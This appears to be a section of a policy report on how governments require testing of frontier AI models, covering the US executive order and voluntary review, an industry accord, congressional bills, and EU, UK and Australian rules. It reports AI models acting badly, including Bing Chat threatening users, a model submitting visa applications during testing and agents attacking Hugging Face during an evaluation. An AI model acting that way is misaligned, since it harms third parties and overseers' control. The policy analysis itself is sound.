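Casper and colleagues think governments should start with rules that generate the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules.

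The proposal has 15 goals. Governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would register frontier models, publish basic information about them, assess their risks and have an outside body assess those risks as well. Developers would also document their risk reduction plans, security, computing power and shutdown procedures, monitor how people use the models, and report incidents. Authorities would get these documents in full, with redacted versions available to the public. The remaining goals are to protect whistleblowers, label AI-generated content, and let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

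Casper and colleagues judged that, as of February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and Britain only one, through AISI. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts make the comparison. California's SB 53 has since introduced versions of several of the goals.

Their best argument is that without such rules, companies have a reason not to create evidence at all. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. Voluntary disclosure does not fully solve this. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report explaining how its decisions had led to them, and a government that waited for that kind of evidence might never get it.

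Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that 15 requirements would be a heavy burden. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. This reply is convincing for registration and basic documentation, but less so for outside assessments, which can take weeks and may be expensive for a smaller company. It also does not address Reynolds's concern about losing access to foreign models. The second objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happened, it would be because the new information had persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

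The earlier example suggests a limit to their argument. A reporting rule that gave the government the better test result would be worth up to $0.28bn, even if it prevented no harm directly. A rule that provided only the weaker result would be worth nothing for that decision, because the result could not change what the government did. Officials should therefore ask how each document they require could change what they do.

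One way to do this is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a government could announce that it will make developers restrict certain biology functions if a new laboratory trial finds that AI doubles novices' success rate, and that it will relax the existing limits if two large trials find no such effect. People who disagree about what the trials will show might still accept the same plan. Agreeing in advance would also give test results a set consequence, which they lack in Britain.

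The advocates of stronger evidence are closer to this position than the argument between the two sides suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, for setting vague milestones such as a taxonomy of risks and for not disclosing that five of the 17 had business ties. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong. The article asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". It also supports a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though it does not specify what role regulators should play. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments should make companies produce the evidence.

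### Whether tobacco and fossil fuels are good comparisons

Casper and colleagues compare the AI debate to the tobacco debate of about 1965 and the fossil fuel debate of about 1985, when industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. To illustrate the similarity, they print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without reasonably positive evidence, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the Lofgren letter.

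The similarity between the quotations proves little, because a call for more evidence sounds much the same whether or not the danger is real. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real, so their examples can't show how often early warnings are right. By contrast, biologists restricted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years as researchers learned more about the risks.

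The evidence also differed. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of smokers, and the tobacco industry was disputing harm that scientists had already measured. For AI and biological weapons, the trials are small and nobody has observed the harm. Unlike tobacco companies, AI developers publicly treat their own products as potentially dangerous.

The comparison with tobacco and oil works better on the question of who holds the evidence. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harm than they told the public, and AI developers also know more about their models than they publish. AI developers also fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Given the history of tobacco and oil, governments have good reason to demand a company's records when it says the evidence is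 too weak, but they cannot infer from that history what the records will show.

Damage to the ozone layer may be a closer parallel for risks that nobody has yet observed. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, which led researchers to look for it. Researchers could measure ozone directly, but a government checking a prediction about AI and biological weapons has to rely on harmless substitutes, such as the virus in the Massachusetts trial, and judge how well they represent the real danger.

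## How the United States moved from voluntary tests towards required ones

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order asking AI developers to evaluate the safety of their models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). By December 2026, Trump's own officials were reviewing frontier models before release, and six companies had promised to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Federal law still does not require developers to have their models tested, but the largest developers are not entirely free to refuse.

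### Why the White House changed course

The United States moved towards required tests mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. AISI published its own tests of the model that month, so the public had some independent evidence as well as the developer's.

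IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed White House sources, that Trump's advisers were split into three camps over what to do. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, favoured innovation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

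The third camp largely won. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later version made it voluntary and allowed 90 days, which the White House cut to 30 before Trump signed the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The camps seem to have disagreed mostly about how much control was worth its drawbacks, so better test results might not have resolved the dispute.

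### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. One section sets up a secret test and a voluntary review for frontier models.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. Officials had 60 days to develop it and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. The NSA director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

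Under the review, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. Trump also tells officials in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

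Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. A month is probably enough for many automated cyber tests, but it would be too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in Massachusetts.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

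Many risks fall outside the order because only cyber capability makes a model "covered". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted human control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security. It adds that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money, and gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

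The order gives the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, now called CAISSI, no role of its own, although officials must consult the head of its parent body. A department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. The publication also quotes an argument that the government needs its own testers to check developers' warnings, because developers have good reasons to raise the alarm about their models but also a commercial interest in advertising how capable the models are.

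In the order, Trump referred to "new national security considerations" but cited no test, study or incident as evidence. The order is public, but only people the government chooses to tell can know what the benchmark measures or where the threshold lies.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews by their 1 August deadline, and on 4 August they presented it to companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

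The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported, and in mid-October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran an article on the questions it left open.

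Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the last two terms aren't clearly defined. One source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". A company could therefore struggle to tell whether its next model will be covered.

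The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo, and officials specified that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. But a voluntary American review was never likely to reach Chinese developers. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that companies take part to stay in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. Some American developers of open-weight models told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

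During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Access is limited for employees, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The tested model is therefore similar to the one customers will get, but there is less time to fix a problem, and the company may already have been using the model internally for months. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a review just before release could have come too late to prevent it.

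### The argument over secrecy

The White House has hardly explained why it will not publish the framework. Forlini (2026) writes in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the reason could be national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions from adversaries and to protect developers' unreleased models. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the name of the official who decides, because companies at the briefings have already heard whatever the framework contains on these points.

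The critics want different things from regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects the closed process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Both would need to see the framework, the non-profit to judge whether it is strict enough and Thierer to judge whether officials treat companies alike. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling".

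Outsiders also can't check the results. If the NSA's director decides that a new model is below the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model is weak, the threshold is too high, or the testers gave the model too little computing power to show what it can do.

Allied governments have a more practical concern, because it is unclear who the trusted partners will be and whether any foreign government qualifies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to AISI, which can test most unreleased models only if developers agree.

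The White House could fix much of this without revealing any test questions. It could publish its criteria for trusted partners, such as which industries are eligible, what security they need, whether foreign governments can apply, and how an organisation can challenge a refusal. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without public criteria outsiders cannot tell whether officials and developers are choosing partners for their security needs or their connections. The government could also report how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many models crossed the threshold. Members of Congress with security clearance could examine the benchmark.

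Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Others have called for public reporting of incidents, which the framework has no process for. Either change would probably need a law to last, because a later White House could withdraw a voluntary framework as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's order.

### Whether voluntary review is already licensing

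Thierer called the system "de facto licensing" in August, and Conner used a similar phrase in October. The best evidence for this is that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available. They also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said later that month that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

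A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market has a strong reason to volunteer for tests. Even before then, in May, sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people expected the August framework to resemble the reviews already taking place.

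But one intervention is not a licensing system. OpenAI had agreed to share new models with government testers well before the order, so its cooperation in July is weak evidence of coercion. The framework excludes open-weight models and will probably exclude companies with less advanced systems too. Government approval may now be close to a practical requirement for a handful of American companies with closed models, but not for anyone else.

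If the system works like a licence, it lacks the protections that a licensing law normally gives developers. Such a law can set out the criteria, require officials to decide by a deadline and let a company challenge a refusal in court. A company that "voluntarily" delays a release may have no formal decision to challenge. Formal licensing could therefore be less arbitrary than the current system, even if its rules were stricter.

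The administration argues for a voluntary system on the grounds of innovation and cooperation. In the order, Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. A voluntary system is also faster to set up. Officials designed the framework in two months, while Congress has not yet passed a law on testing. Officials can also revise a voluntary arrangement quickly when a new kind of model appears. None of these benefits requires the arrangement to be secret.

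### The September accord

On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed a one-page accord at the White House. Microsoft had attended the August briefing but is not a signatory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

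The companies promised to have internal controls that make their technology behave as intended, and to fix problems promptly. External auditors are to check that these controls work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The accord therefore covers models acting on their own, which the June order largely left out.

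Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Developers and outside investigators have published accounts of several of these incidents, but the companies hold the full records. Trump posted the accord online, so anyone can read what the companies promised, but it will be harder to find out whether they keep those promises. TechSpot notes that they can apparently choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings, and face no stated penalty for breaking an agreement that Trump called "morally binding".

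The people involved disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text is consistent with Amodei's view, since it mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The day he announced the accord, Trump also ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The task force he created in October is therefore called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends around 12 February 2027.

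The task force first acted in response to an incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could fill part of the gap in incident reporting, at least for officials. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

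The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, writes that the report will cover cyber risks (including those to critical infrastructure), biological and other dual-use risks, and how to keep models under control and decide who is accountable for them. That scope is well beyond the cyber threshold in the June order. If the White House publishes the report, outsiders can compare the advisers' evidence with whatever policy follows.

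On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

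The commitments remain voluntary, but Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), suggests that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That seems fair, since a company that misses a public date will have to explain why.

However, a deadline for hiring an auditor does not ensure a useful audit. The auditors may start a month before any minimum standards exist, and each company will apparently write its own. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. The safety auditors also have no set date by which to finish. The task force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it may have to make its recommendations before it sees a completed audit.

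OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside assessors, but it is unclear whether these count as auditors under the accord. If they do, the December deadline may change little at those two companies. Auditing methods are also unsettled, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are changing faster than those methods. The public will probably be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the auditor's work will be difficult unless auditors can publish what they tested and found.

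### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give officials direct powers over frontier models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the testing and how much the law would require.

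| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies |
| What a model must meet | No binding federal safety standards | The requirements for a federal licence | Safety standards set by the government |
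| How officials can stop a release | A power to block dangerous models | Refusing the approval that every advanced model needs | An order from the commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, which would let officials adapt as the science improves. But without a binding standard, they could receive a worrying test result and still have to argue about whether it justified blocking the model. Britain has the same problem because it has not decided which levels of risk are acceptable. The MONITOR Act would avoid some of this by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

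Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under it, government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, so even models that were never released could need testing. That would close an important gap in the voluntary framework, but unreleased models could still cause harm during the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the tests would also need to be run safely.

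Using government testers would stop developers from choosing their own assessors, but the government would need far more testers than CAISSI now employs. Independent organisations might be able to hire faster and pay more, but under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, much would depend on who chose and paid them.

The draft SAFE AI Act would also let CAISSI regulate the pace of AI development. The centre could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce with today's measurements, since even METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic was very uncertain. A limit on resources such as computing power would be easier to check, but companies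 could still find ways to do more with the same amount.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whether or not anyone predicted the harm. This could help victims of a break-in recover their losses, and it would give companies a financial reason to supervise their agents even where no test exists.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Until the new evaluations produced evidence, the secretary would have to base any halting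 order on existing sources, such as the NSA's classified benchmark and the developers' own reports.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the earlier bipartisan draft would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years. California could therefore keep SB 53 and add to it. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, but states could still act if the federal system proved weak.

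The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills if they want the next Congress to consider them. Democrats will have more power then, but a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release. They will have to choose without seeing the framework unless the White House shows it to them.

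## Testing rules and regulators in Europe, Britain, Australia and Asia

The European Union can already block a dangerous model, a power that members of the US Congress are still debating. Britain has no such power, although it has one of the most experienced testing institutes in the world. Australia chose in 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws but changed its mind within a year. In Asia, China requires many AI services to pass a test before launch, while Japan and Singapore rely on cooperation.

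### What the EU makes developers test

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers often estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

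6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it above the EU's threshold but below California's 10²⁶. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the list if it is just as capable, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong there.

In the Act's preamble, the legislators said they were worried about models that help people make weapons or hack computers, and about models that copy themselves. As evidence they cited what "international approaches" had identified, but no test results. Few results existed when negotiators settled the main terms in December 2023, because the first government testing institutes were only weeks old. The EU therefore acted on predicted harm, and many of its requirements were for developers to produce evidence.

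Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The evaluations must include adversarial testing and follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". When this duty took effect in August 2025, most of the dangers had no agreed protocols, and the European standards are still late.

A Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

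Under the safety chapter, a company has to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It decides beforehand how much risk is acceptable, tests the model, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report, normally due before release, explaining why the remaining risk is low enough. The company also has to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

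### A duty to use methods that are still changing

The code lists kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials, but does not set particular tests or pass marks, so the testing it requires can change as the science advances. If the EU had written AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks into law in 2025, developers would now have to run a test that the best models solve every time.

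The disadvantage is that a developer and the Commission can disagree about what the state of the art was when a model was released. Suppose a company gives its model 2.5 million tokens for each hacking task, and the model fails the difficult ones. That might have been a reasonable test in early 2025, but it is much harder to defend now that AISI has shown that models can complete far longer tasks with 50 million tokens. AISI is a British institute with no regulatory powers, but it can in practice raise the standard that developers have to meet in Europe by publishing results like this.

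A vague duty is also harder to enforce. Before fining a company for poor testing, the Commission would have to show that better methods existed and that the company should have used them. It could much more easily prove that a company did no adversarial testing or refused to hand over its results. The first penalties, if there are any, may therefore be more for missing documents and refused access than for poor testing.

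### How the Commission can check the results

The duty carried no penalties in its first year, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself and obtain the access needed to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

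The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can ask to use the model and see its source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. But developers do not need its approval to release one.

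The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, that is €600m. California's limit is $1m per violation, so a large developer has more reason to worry about EU fines than Californian ones, if it believes the Commission will act.

A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining why it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs on the systemic-risk list. The Commission can then evaluate the model but does not have to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

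The panel's weakness is that its members often know only what developers publish, although they can ask the Commission to request more. Alerts may work best for open-weight models, which scientists can test freely, but an order to withdraw one would achieve little.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Companies whose models have systemic risk received extra questions about their testing and safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

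The Commission had reason to want its own sources. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. By November, Uuk reports, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

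The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, while several of the year's worst incidents involved models that nobody outside the company could use. The Commission can ask how a company manages the risks from such models, but its power to restrict a model that stays inside an American laboratory is less clear.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is perhaps a third the size of AISI's technical staff, though AISI lacks the EU's right to demand access to a model.

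In November, three non-profit groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and said the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, but four months is a short time to question a company, evaluate a model and prepare a case that would survive in court.

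### What Britain said about the danger

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that humans must remain in control of AI. He said the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Burnham's main evidence was a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had sent him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of him reading parts of it aloud. AISI wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that evidence suggests this is speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace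 human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is striking, but he did not give the numbers, and victims may have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. The statistic is good evidence for improving cyber defences now, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will escape human control. On that question, the government relied on AISI's judgement.

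In response, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the Budget provided another £500m for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In October, the AI minister, Narayan, had already announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

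Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to developers for independent evaluation, but he did not propose requiring developers to take up the offer. Ministers have therefore accepted that someone independent should check developers' work, but have not given anyone the right to do so.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, may change that. It mostly regulates possible victims of cyberattacks, such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith's reading is right, Britain could gain the power to test particular models without requiring tests of every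 model.

### Whether a testing law would cost Britain its access

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, went further than Burnham's offer and called for independent testing of AI models before release. Business Quarter reports that her call covered open-weight models and that she compared such testing with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. According to Constantin, one of her worries was that AI could speed up access to chemical and biological weapons.

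The next day, 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law for fear of losing access to foreign models, and told the BBC that no country could pass one alone. He also said that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

Britain could lose access to AI models in two ways. A developer might stop selling a model there, which would hurt businesses and leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. Or it might keep selling the model but stop giving AISI early access. Officials fear that a new regulator could have this second effect, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin. Losing early access would matter, since AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

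The first fear has some precedent. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, although the dispute was mainly about data protection rather than safety tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic still answer to the Commission under a law that allows it to inspect their models and fine them. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer gives up much less by leaving Britain. Reynolds could reasonably say that Britain can't take the same risk as the EU.

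Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee found ten gaps in the country's rules, and Reynolds's objection applies to some more than others. A duty to report serious incidents would probably not drive away a company that already has to report them in California and the EU. A testing duty could also carry less of that risk if Britain accepted tests by the American or European authorities, because developers would not need a separate evaluation for a fairly small market. But Britain would then depend on those authorities to test well and share their results.

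### The Manchester Compact

Britain's government wants an international agreement on AI regulation during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that this would come before any dedicated British legislation, though Burnham has kept open the option of acting before the negotiations finish.

He wants the Manchester Compact to contain four "guardrails":

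- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is used for good, in fields such as science and medicine, and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies. When Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories and some of them thought intervention was necessary. He did not say whether they would accept limits on redaction, which may matter more to evaluators than working on site.

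The G20 is a sensible place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. A rule that applied in every large market would answer Reynolds's objection, since developers could not avoid it. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind its members. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections will make the United States more willing to agree.

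The guardrail on control is the hardest to test. AISI has told the prime minister that there is no reliable evidence on whether people could control a much more capable model, so governments cannot yet check this the way they can check whether a company reported an incident within three days. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which should show how much of the compact testers could verify.

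### Australia's change of mind

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing before use. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing them until officials had checked whether existing laws were adequate. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators instead of the guardrails, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to advise on new risks.

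On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that safeguards for frontier AI would be mandatory after all. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presents the plan as a response to the Medicare portal incident. Developers would have to:

- assess the risks of their systems
- strengthen cybersecurity and keep security controls in place during both development and deployment
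- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish safety and security frameworks and keep them up to date
- report incidents promptly to the government.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, and could impose "significant" penalties. The government also published a review of the incident, and Albanese said it would accept all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to make it a crime for a company to create a model and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

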